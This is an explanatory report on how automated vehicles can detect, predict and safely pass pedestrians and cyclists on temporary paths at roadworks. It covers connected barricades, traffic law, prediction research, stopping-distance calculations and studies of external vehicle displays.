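With data one second old, a car at 30 mph has moved 13.4 metres since the measurement. The car can correct for this because it measures its own movement. It can't correct for the walker in the same way, since a person can turn or stop at any moment. The walker could be anywhere within a circle of radius

r = e + v × t

where e is the position error, v the walking speed and t the age of the data. At 4 feet per second, v is about 1.2 metres per second. If the walker was last measured in the middle of the path, r has to be below 0.76 metres for the car to be sure that they are still behind the barricades.

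| Source of the position | Error | Age | Radius | Below 0.76 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vest with good corrections | 0.02 m | 0.1 s | 0.14 m | Yes |
| Vest near buildings | 0.4 m | 0.1 s | 0.52 m | Yes |
| Vest with an error like that at the Wise County base station | 1.5 m | 0.1 s | 1.62 m | No |
| Tracking in FHWA's simulation | 2 m | 0.2 s | 2.24 m | No |
| Perfect measurement, one second old | 0 m | 1 s | 1.2 m | No |

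Some of these errors are averages, so even the first two rows don't guarantee the right answer. The reported position of the barricades also has an error, and a runner or cyclist travels farther than a walker in the same time.

A 2-metre error is larger than the 1.5-metre width of the path. It could make the car brake needlessly for a walker on the path or, much more dangerously, treat someone who had stepped into the lane as still on the path. The vehicle's own sensors would have to determine which side of the barricade the person was on.

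The same 2-metre error matters far less for a simpler message that someone is somewhere on the path. The path is 61 metres long, so the error rarely affects whether the message is correct. There is also plenty of time to send the message. At 30 mph, a car 500 metres away takes about 37 seconds to reach the base station, and FHWA's stopping sight distance at that speed is only 61 metres.

A person who suddenly stepped out through a gap would reach the side of a passing car's path in about 1.25 seconds. A processing delay of 0.2 seconds and another 0.3 seconds to confirm a new track would use up 40 percent of that time. So connected fencing could probably warn the vehicle in time that it was approaching an occupied path, but it couldn't be relied on to stop the car for someone who had just left that path.

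### Power, moved devices and stale data

If each barricade is 6 feet long, the example street needs 34 of them along the path. Virginia Tech's cone unit runs for about 20 hours on one charge, so fitting one to every barricade would mean recharging or swapping 34 batteries a day. The contractor could fit units only at the four corners, but then a van could push a middle barricade out of line without any unit reporting it.

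The base station redraws its boundary whenever a cone moves by more than 5 cm. Near buildings, the position error is several times larger than that, so the station may sometimes redraw the boundary when no cone has moved. The software also cannot distinguish a barricade that a worker moved on purpose from one that the wind blew into the lane. A unit left switched on in the back of a truck could stretch the boundary down the street.

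The electronics can also be a hazard. The cone unit weighs less than 2 pounds, but Talledo Vilela and colleagues were concerned that a fast car could throw it at nearby workers, so they tethered it to the cone with a steel cable. Their budget didn't cover the standard crash tests. On an encroaching path, members of the public would be closest to a flying unit.

Old data can be wrong even when every device works. Colorado's transport department told Insignares and Gonzales that its feed starts with planned events entered by traffic-centre staff, and Caltrans said its feed starts with approved lane closures. But crews finish early, overrun or don't turn up. The standard includes a time stamp, which lets a vehicle give less weight to an old record. Deleting old records automatically is riskier, because if a closure expired while the crew was still working, the map would show the traffic lane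 as open with people in it.

### Forged messages and privacy

Someone with a radio could try to send false messages. A false report of a pedestrian would make cars brake, and a false report of a reopening could direct them towards a path full of people. To prevent this, American V2X systems use digital signatures, which let a receiver check that an approved device sent the message and that nobody has altered it. But a signature doesn't show that the content is true. The base station in Wise County could have signed all its messages and still been 1.5 metres out.

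Privacy depends on which device produces the position. A vest that reports its location up to ten times a second records where a worker has been throughout a shift. Workers can be asked to accept this, but someone walking to the shops can't practically refuse a camera on the only open path. The vehicle doesn't need the person's identity, so a roadside unit could process its images on the spot, delete them, and broadcast only that a pedestrian is at a certain position, or just that the path is occupied. Lidar and thermal sensors would also record less identifying detail than an ordinary camera.

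### Whether vehicle makers use the feeds

General Motors and Google both had members in the working group for the Connected Work Zones standard, which shows that the industry is interested, but there is less evidence of use. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a trucking company used the county's feed to give its human drivers messages about lane closures and the presence of workers, according to USDOT. The automated car in the Pennsylvania demonstration used roadside radio, but it was a research vehicle. Neither example shows that a commercial automated vehicle changes how it drives because of a roadworks feed.

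Makers have good reason to be cautious, because most streets have no connected equipment and an automated vehicle has to be able to handle roadworks without it. Once it can, a feed that is patchy and sometimes wrong adds less. The feed is mainly useful at a distance, because a vehicle notified of a closure several streets away can take another route or request remote assistance before it arrives. This needs only the first message, which is the cheapest to provide and the least sensitive to delay.

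### When no alert arrives

A vehicle may receive no alert because the path is empty, or because a battery is flat, a truck is blocking the radio signal, the sensor has missed someone, or the site has no equipment. The vehicle can't tell most of these cases apart.

A regular status message would help with some of them, since its absence would reveal a dead unit. It would not help with missed people. Caltrans reports that a roadside system found more than 90 percent of vulnerable road users when something partly hid them, in tests on existing datasets and in the field. Suppose that a sensor on the example street misses one walker in ten, independently of the others, and that one walker a minute arrives at random. The chance that someone is on the path when the sensor reports nobody is

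1 − e^(−0.1 × 50/60)

or about 8 percent. If the sensor missed people 20 to 50 percent of the time, as the tracking software did in FHWA's simulation, the chance would be between 15 and 34 percent. With a dead sensor it would be 57 percent, the same as having no sensor.

An alert from connected fencing should only make the vehicle more careful, and without one the vehicle should drive exactly as it would on a street without connected fencing. This rule is easier to write than to guarantee in software that learns from examples. If a driving model trained mostly at sites where an alert accompanied every pedestrian, it could learn to treat no alert as evidence that the road is clear. Training it on the same scenes with the alerts removed would reduce that risk and show whether the vehicle still gives way without them.

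### Alerts for people on the path

Connected fencing could also inform the people walking behind it. According to the MUTCD chapter *Pedestrian and Worker Safety*, an agency should advise users before it closes a pavement. A blind pedestrian can't read a printed sign, but a speaker at the entrance could describe where the temporary path starts and ends and which side the traffic is on. This would work without a phone or vehicle detection.

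Warnings about individual cars would be harder to get right. Several vehicles pass each walker on the example street, so people would soon ignore an alert for every one. Extra sound could also mask the traffic noise that blind people use to judge where vehicles are. Vibration avoids that problem, but the person would need to carry a suitable device. Roofigari-Esfahan and colleagues surveyed 25 highway workers, who preferred a combination of sound, vibration and light in every situation, but they were asked about alarms for a job they knew well. A blind pedestrian using the path for the first time would also need to know what to do when the alarm went off, and there may be nowhere to go on a 60-inch path with a fence on one side.

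## How does the vehicle decide when to slow, stop or give way?

With or without an alert, an automated vehicle approaching an encroaching path has to choose a speed and lane position. It has to follow traffic law, predict where the people it has detected will go, and allow for people it hasn't detected. Nearly all the research comes from ordinary streets or simulations without roadworks, so the figures for the example street are calculations rather than test results.

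### Who has priority

Under California's *Vehicle Code section 21950*, a driver must yield to a pedestrian crossing in any marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked crosswalk at an intersection. The section makes no exception for temporary markings, so a vehicle must yield at a marked mid-block crossing even if its map doesn't show one. Someone who steps out of the path between crossings doesn't have this priority. Pedestrians may not suddenly leave "a curb or other place of safety" when a vehicle is too close to stop, although drivers still owe due care to anyone in the roadway. It isn't clear from the section whether a strip of road behind plastic barricades counts as a place of safety.

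In Great Britain, drivers should go "carefully and slowly" where street repairs have closed the pavement and pedestrians are directed to use the road. This is Rule 206 in the Department for Transport's *Alterations to The Highway Code* (2021), which took effect in January 2022. At a zebra crossing, drivers must give way to people on the crossing and should give way to people waiting to cross. "Must" marks a legal requirement. Breaking a "should" rule isn't an offence in itself, but a court can use it as evidence of liability.

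Several jurisdictions also set a minimum distance for overtaking. California's is in *Vehicle Code section 21760*, and Germany's is in *§ 5 Überholen* of the national traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO).

| Situation | California | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a cyclist | At least 3 feet (0.9 m) | At least 1.5 m at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds | At least 1.5 m in towns and 2 m elsewhere |
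| Overtaking a pedestrian in the road | No fixed distance in either section | At least 2 m, at low speed | Same as for a cyclist |
| Too little room | Slow down, and pass only if this doesn't endanger the rider | Wait behind | No exception for narrow roads |

None of these texts specifies whether the distances apply to someone behind a barricade. On the example street, a car 6 feet wide in the centre of the 11-foot lane passes 0.76 metres from the barricades and about 1.2 metres from the body of a walker in the middle of the path. Even with its wheels on the far edge of the lane, the car would be just under 2 metres from the walker. If the British distance applied, the car would have to follow each pedestrian at walking pace for up to 50 seconds, and on a busy path it might never get through. The authorities are very unlikely to have intended that. Rule 206 is the better guide, but it doesn't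 specify a speed for "slowly".

The direction of travel also matters, because these rules cover overtaking. In its reply to *Petition 155962*, the German parliament (Bundestag) accepted that the minimum distance doesn't apply to pedestrians walking on the left side of the carriageway, facing the nearest traffic. People use a temporary path in both directions, so the German minimum would presumably protect only those with their backs to the car, although the others are just as close to it.

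In Austria, a driver overtaking a cyclist or scooter rider at no more than 30 km/h (19 mph) may leave less than the usual 1.5 metres if it is safe, according to oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*. This would be a sensible model for an automated vehicle in a narrow lane beside a path, where it can slow down but has little room to move over.

The manufacturer has to turn these rules into numbers for the vehicle to follow. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who observes an alleged violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

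### Predicting the next movement

Prediction software estimates what a person will do next from their recent positions, and often from camera images and the map as well. Some programs produce several possible paths with a probability for each. Others predict only whether the person will cross in front of the car.

Researchers mostly use two sets of dashcam videos, PIE and JAAD, to study crossing prediction. In the usual test, the software must predict from about half a second of video whether a person will cross one to two seconds later. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) extended the prediction window to four seconds, because a surprised driver needs roughly 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 to 70 km/h.

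The researchers found that people's movement four seconds beforehand was a weak indicator of whether they would cross. At that point, 38 percent of those who later crossed were moving towards the road, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't. Head direction was more useful, since 73 percent of the crossers had turned their heads towards the road, compared with 37 percent of the others. So the researchers trained a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, to check seven cues, including gaze, traffic lights and other people crossing. They combined its score with that of TrEP, an older program that uses only the person's position in the image and the car's speed.

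The table gives the AUC, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen person who crosses as more likely to cross than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers trained all three programs on PIE alone.

| Videos and program | 1 s ahead | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, TrEP | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| PIE, vision-language model | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
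| PIE, both combined | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| JAAD, TrEP | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| JAAD, vision-language model | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| JAAD, both combined | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The combined program did well on PIE, but on JAAD every program was much closer to guessing. JAAD has only 59 usable clips at four seconds, so the last column is uncertain, but the drop is large at every time interval. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) notes that all of PIE comes from Toronto in clear weather. Both datasets show ordinary streets, so if performance drops this much between them, it could well be worse on a street with an encroaching path.

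The car's own speed was the most valuable cue. When Vinkestijn and You told the vision-language model to check only that, it did about as well at four seconds as with all seven cues, and better at two seconds. This is probably because human drivers recorded the videos and slow down for people they expect to cross, so the car's speed partly reflects the driver's own prediction. An automated vehicle can't rely on this cue, because its speed is what the prediction is supposed to determine. If it hadn't yet slowed for someone, the software might even treat the steady speed as a sign that the person wouldn't cross.

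Programs that predict a road user's whole path have similar limits. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reports results from a Waymo benchmark of interacting road users. On average, the closest of its predicted futures ended 1.69 metres from where the road users went, compared with 5.03 metres for an older baseline. That error is still more than the width of a 60-inch (1.52-metre) path. In 38 percent of cases, no prediction was close enough to count as correct.

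### Why ordinary pavements can mislead

Everyone on an encroaching path is in a mapped traffic lane but hardly anyone is crossing it, whereas a person standing in a lane on an ordinary street usually is. Other cues are probably less useful too. People who walk a few feet from moving traffic have good reason to look at it, so a turned head may no longer show who is about to cross. Where there is a solid barricade, people can step out only at its ends and gaps, a pattern that software trained on open kerbs will not have learned.

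Even if a program kept its accuracy, a much larger share of its warnings would be false where few people step out. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports an accuracy of 91 percent on the full JAAD set. The program found 78 percent of the people who crossed, and 74 percent of its crossing predictions were right. These figures imply that about 18 percent of the people in the test crossed, and that the program wrongly predicted a crossing for about 6 percent of the rest. If only one walker in a hundred stepped out of the example street's path, the same error rates would make about nine in ten warnings false, and the program would still miss more than a fifth of the people who stepped out.

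The vehicle should pass the whole path at a speed that doesn't depend on identifying who will step into the road, rather than wait to brake until a crossing is likely. If hitting someone is a thousand times worse than stopping needlessly, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of a crossing is above about 0.1 percent, which on this path would mean braking for nearly everyone. The ratio is illustrative, but any reasonable one leads to the same difficulty.

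Unfamiliar road layouts also make path predictions worse. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained five models on vehicle movements from Waymo's data and tested them on layouts kept out of training. The average error at the end of the predicted path was 13 percent larger than on familiar layouts, and for one model it was 37 percent larger. When the team split the same data at random, the average increase was less than 1 percent. The unfamiliar roads were mostly simple, straight corridors, so unfamiliarity rather than complexity seems to have caused the errors. In a separate test, the team kept the most safety-relevant scenes out of training, and the rate at which predicted paths came too close to other road users rose by about a quarter. All of the roads in these tests matched their maps, unlike a road with a temporary path encroaching on it.

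A vehicle might be able to recognise when its predictions have become unreliable. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) train an extra program to take the first half of a track the vehicle has already observed and predict the second half. They measure how much the prediction error would change the program if it kept learning, and treat a large change as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. The method improved detection of such situations on two driving datasets. On the example street, a vehicle could slow down when it detects one. But the method needs some observed movement, so it can't help with a person who has only just appeared.

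Training on encounters with people walking or cycling on temporary paths at roadworks would be more direct, but the data doesn't exist yet. Zhang and colleagues recorded people driving past simulated roadworks and suggest using the same method to study encounters between vehicles and pedestrians.

### How fast the car can go and still stop

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v and needs t seconds to detect a person and apply the brakes. It covers v × t in that time. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). When d is the distance to the nearest point where someone could appear in front of the car, the car can stop in time only if

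v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving this for the highest safe speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The Highway Code already gives British drivers a version of this rule. Rule 126, reproduced in *Control of the vehicle rules 117 to 126*, advises them to be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear.

A half-second delay is plausible for an automated vehicle, since processing and confirming a new track took about that long in FHWA's simulated junction. Braking at 4 m/s² is firm but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road. The table includes other values for both.

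| Delay and braking | Stopping from 30 mph | Stopping from 15 mph | Highest speed if someone may appear 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 6.4 m/s² (emergency stop, dry road) | 21 m | 7 m | 19 mph |
| 0.5 s, 4 m/s² | 29 m | 9 m | 16 mph |
| 1 s, 4 m/s² | 36 m | 12 m | 13 mph |
| 0.5 s, 2 m/s² (wet road) | 52 m | 15 m | 12 mph |
| 1 s, 2 m/s² (wet road, slow detection) | 58 m | 18 m | 10 mph |

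In the wet-road rows, braking is half as strong, so the stopping distance from 30 mph is about 1.8 times as long. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* gives a more cautious figure of at least double the dry-road distance.

Speed makes more difference than anything else a vehicle can change at short notice. If someone appears 20 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 mph with the values in the second row hits them at about 19 mph. A car travelling at 20 mph stops with more than 5 metres to spare.

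An automated car that reacts faster than an alert driver stops only slightly sooner. The official British stopping distance from 30 mph is 23 metres, made up of 9 metres of thinking and 14 of braking, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Road Traffic Offence Information*. The road-safety charity Brake explains that the thinking distance assumes a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, but that the research organisation TRL puts the average at 1.5 seconds, which adds 11 metres. An automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard needs 21 metres, which is 2 metres less than the alert driver in the official figure and 13 metres less than TRL's average driver.

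### Passing a gap in the barricades

A vehicle that followed the stopping rule strictly could hardly get past an opening where a hidden person might already be stepping out, because the permitted speed would fall to zero as the distance d did. To get past, the vehicle has to assume some limit on how fast people move.

Suppose that a person first becomes visible T seconds before they reach the side of the car's path. If the car is far enough away to stop, it stops. If not, it should keep going and reach the gap before the person does. The longest this can take is the stopping distance divided by the speed, or t + v/(2a). For one of the two options always to work, that has to be no more than T, which gives

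v ≤ 2a(T − t)

A person in the middle of the example street's temporary path takes about 1.25 seconds to reach the edge of a passing car's path. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 6 m/s (13 mph) or less. WZPlanner's normal test speed of 20 mph would be too fast.

Moving the car one foot further from the barricades raises T to 1.5 seconds and the maximum speed to 18 mph. This small shift makes a large difference, but it also brings the car one foot closer to oncoming traffic. If a wet road halves the braking, the maximum for a centred car falls to 7 mph.

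This calculation has serious gaps. A child who runs out at 3 metres per second reaches the car's path in about half a second, so the formula allows almost no speed. A person leaning on the barricade when the car first detects them also arrives sooner. Someone could walk into the side of the car after its front has passed. The car also has to commit to either stopping or continuing, because braking too late to stop can delay it just enough to hit someone it would otherwise have passed. A continuous barricade is safer partly because it leaves fewer places where the car has to make this choice.

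### Four ways to plan for hidden people

The stopping rule, which has the car drive slowly enough to stop if someone appears, is the simplest way to plan for people it can't see. The rule needs no prediction and is easy to check, but it makes the car crawl past every opening.

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance, respecting right of way and taking care where visibility is poor. For a stationary obstacle, its distance formula resembles the stopping rule but assumes the car might accelerate during the delay before braking. Allowing for acceleration of 2 m/s² increases the distance needed at 30 mph from 29 to 33 metres.

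Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids making the car drive very slowly by assuming that other people behave within reasonable limits, such as a maximum walking speed. It guarantees that the car won't cause a crash if everyone keeps to these assumptions and the sensors work correctly. This guarantee rests on a mathematical proof rather than road tests. A car that followed every rule could still hit a child who ran faster than the assumed limit. Beside a path used by the public, choosing that limit is a decision about whom to protect, so engineers shouldn't base it only on average walkers.

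Other planners explicitly represent hidden road users. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) cites some planners that weigh the probability that a road user is hidden from view, and others that seek to guarantee safety against any hidden road user. One way to get such a guarantee is to calculate every place a hidden person or vehicle could reach within a given time, called the reachable set, and keep the car out of it.

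*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) compares three versions of one planner in a simulation where a stationary vehicle may be hidden behind the crest of a hill. The first version reacts only to obstacles it has detected. The second adds a safety filter, which checks each plan against possible hidden objects and intervenes when needed. The third also accounts for those objects when it plans. It slowed before the crest, so the filter never had to intervene, and it stopped in time when a vehicle was there. Slowing early would suit an encroaching path, where the openings are at fixed places. But the simulation had no pedestrians or roadworks, and a stationary vehicle behind a hill is an easier case than a person who can step sideways.

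A vehicle may not need to plan for every possible hidden person. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) uses the nuScenes dataset to find the hidden road users whose presence would most change the car's planned path, by comparing the plans a program makes with and without them. On the example street, this method could distinguish a person near a gap in the barricade from someone behind an unbroken stretch.

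Learned planners copy or generalise from recorded driving, so they may reproduce sensible habits that nobody wrote down as rules. However, the usual tests can't show whether they allow for hidden people. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes two common methods. One compares a five-second plan with what the driver did, and the other lets the planner drive in simulation and counts collisions and departures from the route. If the recorded driver passed a fence at 30 mph and nobody stepped out, a planner that does the same gets a perfect score in the first test and has no collision in the second, even though it may have been going too fast to stop for someone who did.

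More accurate predictions aren't necessarily safer. In tests by Navarro and colleagues, the model that predicted positions most accurately overall produced more paths that came too close to other road users than a simple model with no information about the map or other traffic.

*Dash2Sim* provides the best support for combining the methods. In its simulated roadworks, a rule-based safety check greatly improved a learned planner's score, although the scenes didn't test yielding to people on a path. It would still be sensible to let a learned planner choose how to drive and have a fixed rule limit its speed near every opening. The rule would work even if the prediction was wrong, as long as the vehicle had recognised the path.

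### Too cautious or too late

A car that slows to 13 mph for the path takes about 10.5 seconds to pass the 200 feet of barricades, only 6 seconds longer than at 30 mph. This short delay is worthwhile if it prevents even rare collisions with pedestrians.

How the car slows matters more, because if it brakes suddenly for a false alarm, the driver behind has to react as well. If that driver is following one second behind at 30 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars brake equally hard, the second car will hit the first. Uber's one-second braking delay reduced this danger but made the car respond later to real people. A vehicle that slows gradually before it reaches the path faces this trade-off less often.

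Large speed differences can be dangerous even without sudden braking. FHWA advises agencies to avoid cutting the speed limit at roadworks by more than 10 mph where possible, because larger cuts make speeds vary more and increase the risk of crashes. It also expects drivers to slow down only when they clearly see a reason. A driver behind an automated car that slows to 13 mph for a path that looks empty may not see one. The advice is about speed limits for all traffic, not one cautious car, but it supports slowing in stages and going no slower than the layout requires.

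A car that stops and stays there would block the only open lane on the example street, and impatient drivers might pull out into oncoming traffic to get past. An ambulance might not get through. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) reports that robotaxis in Northern California have stalled in busy intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles.

Regulators have begun to collect data on both kinds of excessive caution. The rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles driven. These figures would be more useful here if they identified events at roadworks, because a company could have a good average even if its cars regularly got stuck beside temporary paths.

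Neither delay nor the risk of being hit from behind justifies passing an occupied path at full speed. The vehicle can avoid most of that risk by slowing early, and a few seconds of delay matter far less than a collision with a pedestrian. The decision is harder at an opening where the vehicle can't rule out a hidden person for a long time. It should creep forward there to get a better view, because waiting may not provide any new information.

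### The cyclist merge on the example street

The law is least clear where cyclists on the example street merge into the traffic lane. Under the British rules, a driver changing lanes shouldn't cut across a cyclist going ahead. That covers a car leaving the closed kerb lane beside a cyclist, but not a car already in the remaining lane when the cyclist moves into it. The most relevant advice for that car is Rule 212, under which drivers should give time and space to a rider who looks over their shoulder, because the rider may be about to pull out.

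California's three-foot rule applies when a driver overtakes a cyclist, but it may not cover what happens before the merge. Bike East Bay's *California's Three Feet for Safety Act* says that no court had decided whether the rule covers riders in a cycle lane, and advises drivers to leave three feet everywhere.

Suppose the cyclist is riding at 10 mph, 30 metres before the point where the barricades force them into the traffic lane. An automated car in that lane is 60 metres behind the cyclist at 30 mph. If neither changes speed, both reach the merging point in 6.7 seconds.

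The car should slow down and let the cyclist in. The gap it needs behind the cyclist when it decides to do so is

u·t + u²/(2b) + g

where u is the difference in speed, t the delay, b the braking and g the gap the car should have left at the end. Here u is 20 mph, or 8.9 m/s. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, gentle braking at 2 m/s² and a final gap of 9 metres, which is two seconds at the cyclist's speed, the total is about 33 metres. The car is 60 metres away and gains 8.9 metres each second, so it has three seconds to make the decision.

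That is enough time if the software predicts the merge. If it relies on the outdated map, it may not react until the cyclist starts to move sideways. If that happens two seconds before the cyclist enters the traffic lane, the car is only 18 metres behind and must brake at 3 m/s² just to avoid touching the bicycle. On a wet road where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it hits the cyclist while travelling about 11 mph faster than they are.

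Detecting that the cycle lane is closed is therefore more useful than predicting a cyclist's movement very accurately. Once the vehicle detects the closure, it can assume that every approaching cyclist will need the traffic lane. A glance over the shoulder helps show when the cyclist will move, but the vehicle doesn't have to wait for it.

The car can sometimes go first. If it is only 20 metres behind when the cyclist is 30 metres from the merge, it draws level after about 2.2 seconds, when the cyclist is still more than 2 seconds from the merge. Passing is safe only if the cyclist stays in the cycle lane until the merge, and many riders would sensibly move over early when they see the barricades. If the cyclist looks back or starts to drift across, the car should give up the pass.

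After the merge, there isn't enough room to overtake within the lane. A 6-foot car, a 3-foot gap and a bicycle about 2 feet wide add up to 11 feet, so the handlebar would touch the barricades and the car would touch the edge of the lane. The British and German passing distances would take up even more space. The Department for Transport advises cyclists to ride in the centre of the lane at narrow points where overtaking would be unsafe, and tells drivers not to overtake where the road narrows.

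So the car has to follow the cyclist past the path. At 10 mph this takes about 14 seconds, roughly 9 seconds longer than at 30 mph. The 9-metre gap also gives the car room to stop if the cyclist falls, since at 10 mph it needs about 5 metres on a dry road and 7 metres on a wet one.

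## How do pedestrians and cyclists judge what the vehicle will do?

People on an encroaching path decide whether to wait or step out partly by watching how the approaching car slows. Researchers have studied these decisions mostly at ordinary crossings and junctions. Many of their experiments test external displays, meaning lights, text or sounds on the outside of an automated vehicle that indicate what it is doing or will do. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications on such displays and found only three about construction-site workers or first responders. Applying any of this research to a temporary path is therefore an inference.

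### Speed, distance and braking

Pedestrians judge what a car will do mainly from its movement. They estimate when it will arrive and compare that with the time they need to cross. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a study of 153 pedestrians filmed at a mid-block crossing in Virginia. Their critical gap, at which a person is about as likely to cross as to wait, was 5.1 seconds. A car at 30 mph covers about 70 metres in that time.

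These estimates can be biased. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), in some studies people were more willing to cross in front of a faster car when the time to arrival was the same. This is probably because the faster car is farther away. Four seconds before arrival, a car is 54 metres away at 30 mph but only 23 metres away at 13 mph. People also accept shorter gaps after a long wait and are more willing to cross when a car stops well back from the crossing.

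Early braking gives people more time to notice that a car is slowing. A car slowing from 30 to 13 mph brakes for 3.8 seconds at 2 m/s² and 1.9 seconds at 4 m/s². The brake lights are at the back, so someone in front of the car has to judge the braking from its movement alone.

However, braking doesn't always mean the car will stop. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, note that it can also indicate caution or uncertainty. On the example street, an automated car might slow to 13 mph to pass the path safely, and a walker at a gap in the barricades could easily think it was giving way. The car would be easier to understand if it finished slowing before the path began and then held a steady speed. Its position in the lane may help too, since a car that moves away from the barricades without slowing further is probably going to pass.

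### How often people signal

Drivers and pedestrians rarely use explicit signals. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, studied 701 interactions at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Observers near each site recorded what one pedestrian and one approaching driver did in each interaction. The table gives approximate averages.

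| Behaviour | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian looked towards the vehicle | 89% |
| Pedestrian slowed or stopped before crossing | 80% |
| Vehicle slowed for the pedestrian | 25% |
| Vehicle stopped for the pedestrian | 17% |
| Pedestrian made a hand gesture | 6% |
| Driver made a hand gesture | 4% |
| Driver honked or flashed the lights | Under 1% |

The team also questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. An earlier video study, *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, likewise found explicit communication "rare to non-existent" in busy traffic.

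Lee and colleagues dropped eye contact from their observations because observers couldn't reliably tell when it happened, although 27 percent of the pedestrians they questioned reported using it. The sites had speed limits of about 50 km/h (31 mph), and the researchers warn that people may signal more on slower roads, at short distances, or when neither side knows who should go first. A narrow lane beside a temporary path could easily meet all three conditions, so gestures may matter more there than these figures suggest.

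### Cars without a driver

To study how people react to driverless cars, some researchers hide the driver so that an ordinary car appears to drive itself. Tran and colleagues report that in early studies of this kind, people largely relied on the same movement cues as they do with ordinary cars. A missing driver may therefore make little difference for most crossings.

The absence of a human driver matters more once the car has stopped. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that when a self-driving car halts, it can be unclear whether it is yielding to someone. A human driver could make this clear with a wave. An automated car stopped beside the example street's path might be giving way to a walker, following a cyclist or waiting for remote assistance, and it would look much the same in each case.

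Virtual reality lets researchers test dangerous situations safely, but people behave differently in it. In the Virginia study, 49 people also crossed a virtual street. They walked at about the same speed but waited for larger gaps, with a critical gap of 7 seconds instead of 5.1. Virtual reality studies may therefore underestimate how readily people step out in front of a real car, even if they are useful for comparing displays.

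Experiments with real robotaxis avoid this problem. *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how pedestrians' trust and behaviour change as they interact with the cars, with 33 people at uncontrolled junctions in a commercial robotaxi zone. A similar experiment beside a temporary path would be more informative than another one using a virtual crossing.

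### The case for external displays

Supporters argue that a display on the car can replace eye contact with the driver and make clear whether a slowing car is yielding. Colley and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 40 people aged 21 to 30. Each person completed 18 trials, taking the role of a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver, with and without a display and with different amounts of other activity. The display was a cyan light band on all four sides of the car that pulsed slowly when the car was yielding. The researchers didn't tell participants what it meant.

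| Average rating | Without display | With display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 | 0.51 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 | 0.47 |

The effect size is partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1, and values above about 0.14 usually count as large. People clearly liked the display, but it didn't significantly change how long pedestrians waited before entering the street. The automated car always yielded in the tested encounters, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would trust the light too much.

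Critics argue that the car's movement already gives people the information they need, and that an external display competes for their attention. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) found that its display helped some pedestrians but could also distract them. Tran and colleagues note that virtual reality studies tend to show the clearest benefits, while studies using physical prototypes or hidden drivers give more mixed results.

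### Overtrust and several cars

An accurate display on one car can mislead someone about another car. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested this by having 45 people cross a virtual four-lane street in front of two automated cars, one in the near lane and one in the next. Each car had no display, a message about itself ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop").

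The table covers cases where one car yielded and the other didn't. It shows how many people the yielding car's message misled.

| Yielding car | Display on the other car | Misled by "Walk" | Misled by "Braking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far lane | None | 53.3% | 11.1% |
| Far lane | About itself | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| Far lane | Instruction | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| Near lane | None | 42.2% | 15.6% |
| Near lane | About itself | 4.4% | 28.9% |
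| Near lane | Instruction | 4.4% | 31.1% |

The rows without a second display are the most relevant to today's streets, where most cars have no display. Suppose an automated car in the example street's remaining lane stops and shows "Walk" to someone at a temporary crossing while an ordinary car approaches from the opposite direction. The message is correct for the first car, but it could lead the person to cross without checking for the second.

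Ye and colleagues couldn't directly observe whether a message had misled someone, so they counted a person as misled if both their time looking at the non-yielding car and their waiting time were unusually short. The participants were aged 20 to 28, and 35 of the 45 were transport researchers or practitioners, so the percentages may not apply to the public.

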